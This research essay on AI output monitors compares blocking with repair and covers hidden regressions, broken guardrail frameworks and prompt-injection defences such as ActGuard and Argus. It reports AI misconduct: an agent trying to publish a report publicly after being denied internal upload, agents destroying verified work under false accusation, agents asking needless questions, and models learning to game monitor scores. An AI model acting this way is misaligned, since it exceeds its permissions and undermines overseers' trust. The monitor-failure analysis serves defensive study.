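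| Per 10,000 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 100 | 200 |
| Unsafe drafts that the monitor repairs | 95 | 190 |
| Unsafe answers delivered | 5 | 10 |
| Share of delivered answers that are safe | 99.95% | 99.90% |

Someone who keeps only the delivered answers will struggle to notice the change. If they read 1,000 answers from each version, they have a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong with the old version and a 37% chance with the new one. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level requires about 47,000 delivered answers from each version, but only about 2,300 drafts.

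The doubling matters even though it has affected few users so far. The company may offer the same model in another product without the monitor, or the monitor may stop working for an hour. The 95% repair rate could also fall, because the new version may make mistakes that the monitor doesn't detect.

User reports don't fill the gap, because nobody can report a dangerous dose that the monitor replaced before anyone read it.

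### Blocked answers have no outcome

Keeping the drafts lets a reviewer judge whether a blocked answer was dangerous, but the reviewer still can't observe what the user would have done with it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives this problem its name and illustrates it with bail. Researchers can find out whether a defendant would fail to return to court only if a judge releases them before trial. Because judges choose whom to release, the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. A program that predicts who will fail to return may look accurate for the released defendants, but nobody can check its predictions for those who were detained.

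Suppose a safety monitor blocks 200 of 10,000 answers and the company hears of no injuries. The blocks may have prevented 200 injuries or none, and the record would look the same. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem as pervasive, especially where earlier decisions screen people in or out. A safety monitor similarly screens out answers. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

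A common way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often don't work for selective labels, even if the data include everything relevant to the decision. This could happen with a monitor that blocks every answer scoring above a threshold, because no delivered answer would have a score like those of the blocked ones.

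*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under strong assumptions. The recorded facts must account for which outcomes are missing, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. The first assumption is fairly realistic here, because an engineer can record everything a monitor reads, which couldn't be done for a judge. The second fails when the monitor uses a fixed threshold, because some answers then have no chance of reaching a user.

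One way around this is to compare lenient and strict decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this comparison among judges who received their cases more or less at random. A developer could assign users at random to one of two thresholds. Suppose the strict threshold blocks 200 of every 10,000 answers and the lenient one blocks only the worst 100. Any additional harm in the lenient group should come from the 100 answers that only the strict threshold would have blocked. This helps the developer choose between the two thresholds, but it provides no information about the 100 answers that both would block, which are probably the most dangerous.

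Decision-makers can also deliberately release some cases to learn how they turn out. A developer could reasonably do this with an answer that might be slightly rude, but not with one that recommends an overdose. For agents, prefix branching in a test environment can supply the missing outcome.

### Agents trained behind a shield

Reinforcement learning experiments have measured how much a monitor can hide. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player loses by crashing into a snake's body. Their shield calculates how likely each available move is to lead to a collision within the next few steps, and blocks the risky ones. An "informed" shield also subtracts 100 points from the agent's reward for each blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games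 with a strict shield and 1,000 without any shield.

| How the agent trained | Games won with the shield | Games won without it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict informed shield | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient informed shield | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, the four agents' results were so similar that chance could explain the differences. Without it, the agent trained behind the ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained with no shield. Könighofer and colleagues explain that when a shield blocks an agent's unsafe moves, the agent never receives the penalty for crashing, so it can mistake those moves for safe ones. Telling agents about blocked moves helped, but they still did much worse than the agent that had learned from its own crashes. This may be because the shield penalises moves that could lead to a crash several steps later,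 which makes the danger harder to learn.

The same thing can happen with any shield that corrects an agent without telling it. If φ(s, a) is the action that the shield lets through when the agent proposes action a in situation s, the agent's reward is

r(s, φ(s, a))

An unsafe proposal that the shield replaces with a safe action therefore earns the same reward as proposing the safe action directly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind an ideal safety filter (the usual robotics term for a shield), which blocks only what it must, does not reduce the performance the agent can eventually reach. But the proof requires the same filter to stay in place after training, so it doesn't cover what the agent would do without the filter.

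Later experiments confirm that removing the filter can be harmful, and they test a remedy, penalising the agent more for larger corrections. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight, with a maximum score of 250. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports tests in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

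| Experiment | Training | Result with the filter | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| | Filter and small penalty | 214 | 31 |
| | Filter and a penalty ten times larger | 211 | 211 |
| Navigation, *CBF-RL* | No filter or penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| | Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
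| | Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |

The filter again hides large differences. The two drones that trained with a filter scored almost the same while it was on, but one of them was nearly useless without it. In the navigation tests, once the filter was removed, training with the penalty alone worked almost as well as training with both the penalty and the filter. So it was mainly the penalty that taught the agent to avoid obstacles by itself.

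An agent that scores well without the filter is not necessarily safe. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, all the drones in the comparison of penalties broke their safety limits, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) report an earlier, more encouraging result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. They treat every intervention during training as if the run had ended in failure, and prove that, if training succeeds, the agent is almost as safe without interventions as the backup controller that corrected it.

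Researchers disagree about whether to keep the shield after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that developers may discard it once the agent has learned an optimal policy, while *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The experiments support keeping the shield unless the agent was trained with a penalty for corrections and has passed safety tests without it.

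A language model doesn't normally learn while it answers users, so adding a monitor won't by itself make the model worse. But tests with the monitor on are poor evidence of how the model would behave without it. If a developer trains the model on the monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to pass the monitor rather than to be safe, which would make those verdicts less informative.

### When the monitor never receives the evidence

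A low number of interventions can also mean that the monitor isn't receiving everything it should check. Monitors usually read a record of events that a software framework assembles, with separate fields for content such as messages, tool calls and images. If the framework puts relevant content in a field the monitor doesn't read, the application can keep working normally and nobody is alerted.

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirms 18 failures of this general kind in 11 software projects. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building monitors, a detector correctly recognised a forbidden pattern, but the framework didn't pass the result to the step that decides whether to block, so the text went through. In another project, Invariant, the policy checker found a forbidden tool call inside a message, but the framework had marked only the outer message as awaiting action, so the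 system ignored the violation.

Liao ran software as it was just before and just after public repairs. In each test, Liao placed a known marker, such as a forbidden tool name or a fake password, only in the part of the record that the repair affected. A case counted if the monitor missed the marker or the system failed to act on it before the repair, and the repair fixed this. Fourteen of the 18 failures affected a point where the system enforces its policy, for example by blocking text or interrupting a tool call. In five cases that Liao examined further, ordinary tests of the software passed despite the fault.

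These numbers don't measure how common the problem is, because Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce. A random batch of 55 code changes produced no confirmed cases. Liao also compared only the faulty version with the repaired one, so the study doesn't show that an update broke a working monitor. Eight of the cases involved a new type of input that an existing policy did not yet cover. Still, these cases show how a monitor can fall behind as a framework changes.

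A monitor with such a fault will look less intrusive than a working one because it intervenes less often and causes fewer false positives. Developers can check for the fault by sending markers through every field after each update. These tests need no user data and show whether a broken connection might explain a drop in interventions.

### A correction is also information

A developer who counts interventions can also detect faults that are hard to find in the delivered answers. In the example of the two model versions, suppose the monitor also changes 1% of safe drafts. Interventions then rise from 194 per 10,000 answers with the first version to 288 with the second, an increase far too large to be likely by chance.

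However, the count can be misleading if the new version makes different mistakes. If the monitor detects only half of the new version's unsafe drafts, it intervenes 198 times, almost as often as before, but the number of unsafe answers that reach users rises from 5 to 100.

#### When detecting and correcting are equivalent

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, prove that an error detector and an error corrector can sometimes be built from each other. They study a system that answers yes-or-no questions in formal logic. A solver, which is a program that decides such questions exactly, produces a verdict v, and a language model turns the verdict into an answer for the user. Let ρ(v) be the correct conclusion from that verdict. Then:

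- **The detector** compares the model's conclusion with ρ(v) and raises an alarm if they differ.
- **The enforcer** delivers ρ(v), whatever the model concluded.

A detector that is sound (raises no false alarms) and complete (catches every wrong conclusion) has to compute ρ(v), so an engineer can turn it into an enforcer by delivering that value. Conversely, an engineer can turn the enforcer into a detector by comparing its output with the model's draft, so corrections in this system need not hide anything as long as somebody keeps the draft.

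An experiment by Huang and Deng illustrates this. They delivered the verified verdict to the user and logged the model's own answer separately. The delivered answers were all correct, so all four models would have looked perfect to anyone who saw only those answers. But when the prompt pressed the model to give the opposite answer, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of cases, Qwen-2.5-14B in 23% and Gemma-3-12B in 17%, while gpt-oss-20B never did. Each figure comes from only 40 cases, but the contrast is clear.

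The detector also has to check the right part of the answer. In other tests, Huang and Deng placed misleading text in the model's input, and 61% of its answers gave the user the wrong conclusion. In 57% of these wrong answers, the model still restated the solver's verdict correctly, so a detector that checked only the restated verdict would have missed them.

The equivalence holds only if the correct answer can be computed, which is rarely possible for open-ended text. As with the painkiller dose, a monitor may detect an error that it can't correct. Turning a correction into an alarm also requires transparency. If a monitor rewords every answer, every delivered answer differs from its draft, so a difference no longer shows that the draft was faulty.

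#### Using interventions to find the cause of a fault

A record of interventions can help researchers find where a fault arises inside a model. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied agents that asked needless questions, such as which draft the user meant when only one fitted the request. They used a fixed rule in place of a human supervisor to mark each needless question. Human annotators who checked the rule's labels largely agreed with them.

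The researchers used these marks to find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished asking from acting. When they shifted the activity along this direction in new test cases, 72% to 100% of the needless questions turned into actions, depending on the model. In four of the five models, the internal activity also indicated that the request was clear even when the model asked about it, so training those models to recognise ambiguity better would probably not fix the problem.

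This is useful evidence that interventions can help with diagnosis, but it comes from one small artificial task. Only five of the 13 model families the researchers considered were suitable, and the study did not use logs of real human interventions, which would be less consistent.

### Keeping the signal, and what it costs

What a developer can learn from a monitor depends on which records they keep.

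| What the developer keeps | What they can measure | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered outputs only | Harmful outputs that the monitor missed | How often the model failed or the monitor intervened |
| Delivered outputs and a count of interventions | The intervention rate | Whether the interventions were justified |
| Draft, delivered output and reason for each intervention | False positives, and what each correction changed | How many faults the monitor missed, unless someone also reviews the outputs that passed |
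| The same, plus a random sample of drafts that passed | An estimate of the model's failure rate | What users would have done with the blocked outputs |

The draft, the delivered output and the reason need to be kept together, along with the model and monitor versions. Otherwise, a developer who finds more interventions can't tell whether the model got worse or the monitor got stricter. Records of earlier behaviour can also expose faults in the evaluation software. In one experiment by Zavattari and colleagues, a bug added a stray word to the agent's replies, turning "d1" into "d1user", which the software misread. This made the original model look worse than it was, and every attempted improvement look better. The researchers found the bug because the results did not match the model's recorded behaviour.

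Complete records contain the dangerous material that the monitor was supposed to keep from users, so the developer has to protect them well. They also take computing time to produce, because the developer has to finish the drafts that the monitor cut short.

#### Running the monitor without letting it act

AWS's "detect" mode and Guardrails AI's "noop" setting avoid the selective labels problem, because flagged answers still reach users and the developer can observe what happens next. But users also receive the unsafe answers, so the new version in the example would deliver 200 of them per 10,000 instead of 10. That may be acceptable for minor faults in style, but not for dangerous medical advice.

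For serious risks, developers can instead run each new version without the monitor on a fixed set of test prompts, so that no user receives the answers. About 2,300 prompts would usually be enough to detect the rise from 1% to 2%, if they resemble real requests. Developers can also test a new monitor by recording its decisions without acting on them while the old one continues to protect users.

#### Reviewing a sample

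Reviewers who read only the drafts that the monitor changed can find false positives but no missed faults, so they also need to read a random sample of the drafts that passed. With the old version in the example, 9,806 drafts pass and 5 of them are unsafe. A reviewer who reads 200 of these will probably find nothing wrong, but that is compatible with as many as about 145 missed faults. To be reasonably confident that there are no more than 10, the reviewer would have to find nothing wrong in about 2,500 drafts.

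Reviewers can find missed faults faster by concentrating on drafts that scored just below the monitor's threshold. To estimate the total, they must then correct for the uneven sampling by counting each unsafe draft they find as 1/q drafts, where q is the probability that it was selected for review. An unsafe draft that had a 50% chance of review counts as two, and one that had a 2% chance counts as 50.

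A count of interventions in a sample can be a badly wrong measure of how often an agent fails. Zavattari and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that watched only some of the agent's tasks, favoring the kinds it trusted least. In one set of 200 tasks, it intervened 67 times, although the agent failed 91 times. In another set, their fix reduced interventions from 65 to 0, but 17 failures remained in tasks the supervisor hadn't watched.

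#### Privacy

Privacy limits how much of an AI's original drafts a developer should keep. If a monitor removes a patient's name from an answer but the full draft goes into a log, dozens of engineers with access to the log may still see the name. Developers can mask personal details in stored drafts, restrict who may read them, and delete them after a few weeks.

Each of these protections also removes information. If the log masks a name, a reviewer can't check whether it belonged to a private patient or a published researcher. If the developer deletes drafts after 30 days, nobody can search older ones for a newly discovered kind of fault. Counts by subject, model version and type of intervention carry much less risk, and developers can usually keep them longer. In the example, such counts would show the rise from 194 to 288 interventions, but not whether the additional ones were justified.

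## Blocking compared with partial repair

A developer who keeps the drafts can apply different interventions to the same set and compare the results. Verma and colleagues did this with RAIL Guard, the monitor that scores each draft on eight dimensions and has a separate, safety-tuned model rewrite those that fail.

### Three ways to handle 426 failing drafts

The researchers gave four models 1,200 prompts about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. Of the 4,276 answers they could evaluate, 426 scored below 7 out of 10 overall. They put each of these through block-and-retry without feedback, rewriting by the safety-tuned model, and self-repair, in which the original model uses the monitor's feedback to revise its answer. Each procedure allowed up to three attempts.

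GPT-5.2 rated how useful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The failing drafts averaged 4.70.

| Procedure | Reached the threshold | Reached it on five dimensions | Usefulness | Similarity to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 | Not reported |
| Rewriting | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 | 0.758 |
| Self-repair | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 | 0.872 |

Rewriting got nearly every answer past the threshold but cut usefulness by 22.3%. The scale starts at 1, so this is 28% of the drafts' usefulness above the minimum. Self-repair stayed closer to the draft and kept its usefulness, but left about 40% of the answers below the threshold.

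The five-dimension column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity. More than 80% of all answers failed on each of these, whichever model wrote them, and Verma and colleagues argue that editing individual answers can't solve the problem. They also report that self-repair caused no significant loss of usefulness, but the test they cite (p = 0.177) compares self-repair with block-and-retry, not with the original drafts.

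The best procedure depends on what the service does with answers that still fail. If it withholds them, and the answers that pass are about as useful as the average, we can multiply the share that pass by how far their usefulness exceeds the minimum of 1.

| Procedure | Usefulness delivered, all eight dimensions required | Usefulness delivered, five required |
|---|---|---|
| Plain block | 0 | 0 |
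| Block-and-retry | 1.84 | 2.98 |
| Rewriting | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Self-repair | 2.28 | 3.27 |

For the same 426 drafts, rewriting is the best choice if the developer requires all eight dimensions, but the worst of the three active procedures if five are enough.

#### What the experiment can't settle

Verma and colleagues work for Responsible AI Labs, the company behind RAIL Guard, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They also used the same scoring system to select the failing drafts, supply the feedback and determine whether each repair had succeeded. A model given detailed feedback from a scoring system may learn to raise its scores without improving its answers, and the researchers did not have people check the scores.

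The experiment also doesn't test plain blocking, where the user gets only a refusal, as happens with many real monitors. It tests block-and-retry, which gives the user another answer, often a good one. The results therefore show how repair compares with retrying, but not how much better it is than a refusal.

Only about 38 answers, or 0.9% of the total, failed on the safety dimension, so these can make up at most 9% of the 426 drafts. Answers to programming prompts made up 175 of the drafts. A model that is good at adding sources or admitting uncertainty may be bad at removing dangerous medical advice.

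GPT-5.2, which judged usefulness, was also one of the four models under test. If it gives higher ratings to text that resembles its own, its scores would favour the two procedures in which the original models write the final answer. It also gave the failing drafts 4.70 out of 5, so its ratings evidently include little penalty for the faults the monitor found.

Self-repair failed to bring 169 of the 426 answers up to the threshold, and 21 of those (about 5% of all 426) ended up with lower quality than the draft. A service could avoid delivering these versions by comparing each repair with its draft.

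#### Tool calls

Verma and colleagues also tested the monitor on agents, using 400 scenarios with tasks such as handling payments, health records and files. They ran each of the four models on every scenario under four conditions.

| Condition | Runs with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 10.6% |
| Monitor checks only the agent's text | 8.1% |
| Monitor checks each tool call before it runs | 7.7% |
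| The same, and the agent can revise a blocked plan | 7.1% |

The last condition reduced unsafe runs by a third compared with no monitor, but most of this reduction came from the check itself. Blocking a call and letting the agent revise its plan differed by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614).

None of the 31 revised plans replaced one unsafe call with another. This is encouraging, but zero cases in 31 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

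The main text reports task completion of 70 to 71% in all four conditions, but a figure caption gives 34 to 38%. Both ranges suggest the monitor did not stop agents from finishing their work, but the discrepancy makes the exact size of the effect hard to rely on.

### Letting an agent continue

Whether an intervention counts as a block or a repair depends on the unit being measured. A monitor that denies one command has blocked that command, but if the agent then finishes the task another way, the monitor has changed only a small part of the task.

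#### Removing the text that misled the agent

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. A filter can protect the agent by discarding any suspicious document, but the document may also contain information the agent needs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, describe a more selective monitor, which works as follows:

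1. At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools that it is likely to use next.
2. Before the next action runs, the monitor compares the chosen tool with this prediction. It also searches earlier documents for passages that might have led the agent to an unexpected tool, or to details such as an address.
3. A separate model, the verifier, decides whether those passages contain hidden instructions.
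4. The monitor masks only the passages that the verifier confirms, and the agent proposes its action again.
5. The monitor checks the new action, and allows at most two repairs per action.

Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases.

| Defence | User's task completed during an attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 0.9% | 1.4% |
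| PIGuard, a filter | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| ActGuard, GPT-5-mini as verifier | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| ActGuard, GPT-4o-mini as verifier | 24.0% | 1.6% |

The filters stopped nearly all attacks but also nearly all useful work. AgentDyn is especially hard for them because its documents contain legitimate instructions that the agent has to follow. With the better verifier, ActGuard stopped almost as many attacks, and agents completed more tasks than they did with no defence, because fewer attacks disrupted their work.

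The last two rows show how much a repair depends on finding the right passage. About 31% of the passages that GPT-4o-mini marked as malicious were harmless, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5-mini. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, agents completed only half as many tasks as with GPT-5-mini, though slightly fewer attacks succeeded.

Selective masking was about as slow as the filters. An average task took 106 seconds with ActGuard and 54 seconds without a defence. An attacker can also exploit the repair process. When Wang and colleagues repeated the hidden instruction many times, the attack did not succeed more often, but some agents used up their allowed attempts before finishing the user's task.

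#### Stopping one process

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a monitor that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The operating system starts a separate process for each command an agent runs, and Argus pauses a process that tries something risky, such as sending data to an outside server or changing files outside the project. Argus then compares the operation with what the user asked for and what the developer's settings permit, and lets the process continue or stops it.

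Argus stops only the offending process and any processes it started. The command fails, but the agent keeps its earlier work and can try something else. After ten interventions, Argus ends the whole session. Kashyap and colleagues argue that ending the session at the first violation would discard the user's progress and let attackers force restarts at will.

Across four models, Argus reduced the average share of attacks that succeeded from about 55% to 26%, while the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in 27.9% of harmless runs, but task completion fell from 98.4% to just 97.6%.

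CaMeL, an older defence, restricts how the agent may plan its work and use data. Kashyap and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.1 and found false alarms in 4.7% of harmless runs, but task completion fell from 98.4% to 77.0%. The two false alarm rates come from different models, so they aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the defence with six times as many false alarms reduced task completion far less, so a false positive rate is a poor substitute for measuring task utility.

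The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of letting the agent continue. That would require running the same detector twice, once stopping only individual processes and once ending the session. Argus reduces the number of completed tasks only slightly, but it leaves considerable risk, since 39% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.1.

#### Denial with a reason

Claude Code's auto mode relies on the same kind of recovery, returning each denial to the agent with a reason. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue" and says it makes false positives survivable. Even at the pipeline's false positive rate of 0.4%, if false positives occurred at random and each one ended the session, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 tool calls would end early.

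The easier it is to recover from a wrongful block, the stronger the case for also making the classifier more sensitive, accepting more wrongful blocks in exchange for fewer misses. Auto mode starts with a fast check that wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A slower check then reviews everything the fast one flags, which lowers the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises the rate of misses to 17%.

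In one successful denial at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds another path after a block, but doesn't report a recovery rate in either of its two accounts of auto mode. A developer would need that rate to estimate how much a denial disrupts Claude's work.

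Auto mode intervenes even more lightly on what the agent reads. If a web page or file appears to contain hidden instructions, the system adds a warning and leaves the content in place. This avoids ActGuard's problem of masking useful text, but the agent still reads any malicious instruction.

### What a repair can break

Repair is most reliable when a program can identify the faulty part exactly. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) describes an early repair system in which simple rules handled malicious links with 100% accuracy, while a model that corrected false statements reached 80.7%. Unlike finding a bad link, correcting a false statement requires understanding the sentence.

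#### New faults

A repair can create a new fault. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from models that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A user asks for the district of the account linked to order 33333. The model's first query fails because it uses a reserved word as a table name and doesn't include the table that holds the districts. The model repairs both faults but drops the condition that limits the search to order 33333. The new query runs without an error and returns the district of every account.

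A monitor that tested only whether the query ran would accept this repair. Post-SQLFix instead treats the repair as a proposal and accepts it only if all of the following are true:

- The query has fewer detectable faults than before.
- No fault that an earlier repair removed has come back.
- The repair changed only the parts of the query that it needed to change.

The missing condition fails the last test, so the system rejects the repair and asks the model to try again.

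Guo and colleagues measured the effect of this gate on queries that ran but returned no results. A model that repaired these queries introduced 21 new faults without the gate and none with it. The usual method, in which the model works from the database's own messages, introduced 6.

The gate uses the same rules that the researchers used to count faults, so the result of zero faults is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy on the whole benchmark hardly differed, at 45.96% without the gate and 46.41% with it. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a query can pass every rule and still not answer the user's question.

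A monitor for ordinary text has no comparable set of rules, but it can copy the last test. If it flags one sentence of the painkiller answer, it can require every word outside that sentence to stay the same, which means an edit distance of zero there. This would stop a rewriting model from dropping a "not" elsewhere in the answer, though the new sentence would still need its own check.

#### False accusations

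Another weakness of self-repair is that a false alarm prompts the model to correct a fault that doesn't exist. In the example of 10,000 answers, 99 of the 189 flagged answers are safe, so more than half of the correction requests would be mistaken.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents react to false accusations about their work. In each of their 365 tasks, the agent's work is verifiably correct, but a message, file or misleading result then suggests that it caused a later problem. The agent can find evidence in its files that supports the work, but it can't access the facts that would disprove the accusation. It should leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

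In one task, an agent had correctly set up the certificate that a website needs for secure connections. A manager then blamed it for a certificate error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

Of 14 models tested in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.1%. Claude Opus 5 damaged it in 19.7% of runs, and in 59% of those it had already cited the evidence for leaving the work alone.

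These rates don't apply directly to safety monitors. The accusations were about work such as configuration and code, and the researchers designed the tasks so that the agent couldn't determine whether they were true. But a monitor's feedback often puts a model in a similar position, because it comes from an apparent authority and the model can't inspect the classifier behind it. Pressure from an authority also led to the most damage in this study.

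Mao and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without any remedy, the two models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. Instructing the models to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. A gate that held back destructive actions whenever the agent seemed to be giving in to an accusation reduced it to 10.8%. However, every accusation in the benchmark was false, so a gate that prevented all changes would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't show how often these remedies would also prevent a needed correction.

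A developer can apply the same idea to self-repair by sending the model the exact passage and the reason for the flag, and letting it reply that the passage is correct. A separate checker would then have to decide whether the passage is correct, since a model shouldn't be able to dismiss every flag on its own answers.

### Partial answers from the model itself

A model can also learn to leave out dangerous details while it writes, so there is no faulty draft to repair. OpenAI introduced a training method for this with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made their behaviour sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked one question about setting off a pyrotechnic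 charge, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

The new method judges the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h · s

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A partial answer that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6, so training favours it. Explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives also raise the helpfulness score. In reply to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the technical values but offered to draft a list of questions for the equipment supplier.

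Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. But the researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe answers. The two models may have answered different prompts safely, so part of the difference in helpfulness may come from which prompts were included in each average.

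A monitor that checked GPT-5's answer would record no intervention, even though the user got much less than they asked for. To estimate how much the user lost, an evaluator would need a second model without the training, as in OpenAI's controlled comparison.

#### Vague answers are not always safe

Later results are less encouraging about one form of partial answer. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. They scored an answer's utility as its helpfulness if it was safe and 0 if it was not. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility of the 20 models, at 0.56. The average across all models was 0.42, although no model could score highly on the malicious prompts, which often allow little useful help.

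On the ambiguous prompts, high-level answers without instructions were often still unsafe, because they could reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Answers were unsafe much less often when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues preferred vague partial answers to other kinds of refusal, so following users' preferences would lead a developer towards a form of repair that is often unsafe.

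When a model stayed safe, its answers to ambiguous prompts were nearly as useful as its answers to harmless ones, with an average difference of 0.04. Most of the lost utility therefore came from answers that crossed the safety boundary, not from excessive caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all the answers and was among the models tested, which may have affected the ranking.

The label "partial" also covers very different answers. Weidener and colleagues note that a partly compliant answer to a biology request could be anything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer to harmless information. An evaluator who counts partial answers without reading them can't tell these apart. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. The model still refuses everything it would have refused before, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

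### When blocking is the better choice

None of these experiments compares repair with blocking on the same safety failures, but a calculation shows which measurements we would need to choose between them. In the example of 10,000 answers, the monitor flags 99 safe answers and 90 unsafe ones. Suppose that an unaltered safe answer is worth 1, a blocked answer is worth 0, repair keeps 80% of a safe answer's usefulness, and 5% of the unsafe answers remain unsafe after repair.

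Repairing all 189 answers instead of blocking them then saves 99 × 0.8 = 79.2 answers' worth of usefulness. It also delivers 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 unsafe answers. If L is the harm of one unsafe delivery, measured in lost sound answers, blocking is better when

4.5 · L > 79.2

which means when L is greater than about 18. In the earlier scoring of the painkiller answer, a dangerous dose counted as −10, so repair would win. If the judges had scored it at −20, blocking would win.

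#### The effect of rare harm

Let k be the share of usefulness that repair keeps, e the share of unsafe answers that remain unsafe, F the number of safe answers flagged and C the number of unsafe answers caught. The break-even value of L is

L* = (k / e) · (F / C)

The first fraction describes the quality of the repairs and is 16 here. The second is the number of mistaken flags for each correct one. It is 1.1 here and rises as unsafe answers become rarer.

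| Unsafe answers per 10,000 | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe answers caught | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 900 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99 | 90 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 9 | 178 |

Blocking is better than repair on a service under constant attack, unless an unsafe answer does very little harm, but on an ordinary service, where unsafe answers are rare, it is better only if the harm is severe. A test set with many unsafe cases will therefore make blocking look better than it would be on most live services.

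#### Adding the other costs

The calculation so far ignores the value of repaired unsafe answers, such as the painkiller answer without its dangerous dose. If v is the usefulness of an unsafe answer after a successful repair, repair gains a further v(1 − e)C.

A repair may also burden the user more or less than a block would. Let u be the burden of a repair minus the burden of a block. It is positive if people waste time on a weakened answer without knowing it was changed, and negative if a block would have forced them to reword the request or look elsewhere.

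Finally, hidden repairs can delay the discovery that a model has become worse. Let x be the number of additional unsafe answers that reach users because of this delay. The break-even value becomes

L* = [kF + v(1 − e)C − u(F + C)] / (eC + x)

The next table adds one consideration at a time, with v = 0.6, u = 0.3 and x = 2. The last column gives the better choice if one unsafe answer does as much harm as losing 20 sound ones.

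| What the comparison includes | Usefulness gained by repair | Unsafe answers added by repair | Break-even L | Better choice at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged safe answers | 79.2 | 4.5 | 17.6 | Block |
| Also the repaired unsafe answers | 130.5 | 4.5 | 29.0 | Repair |
| Also the users' costs | 73.8 | 4.5 | 16.4 | Block |
| Also the lost signal | 73.8 | 6.5 | 11.4 | Block |

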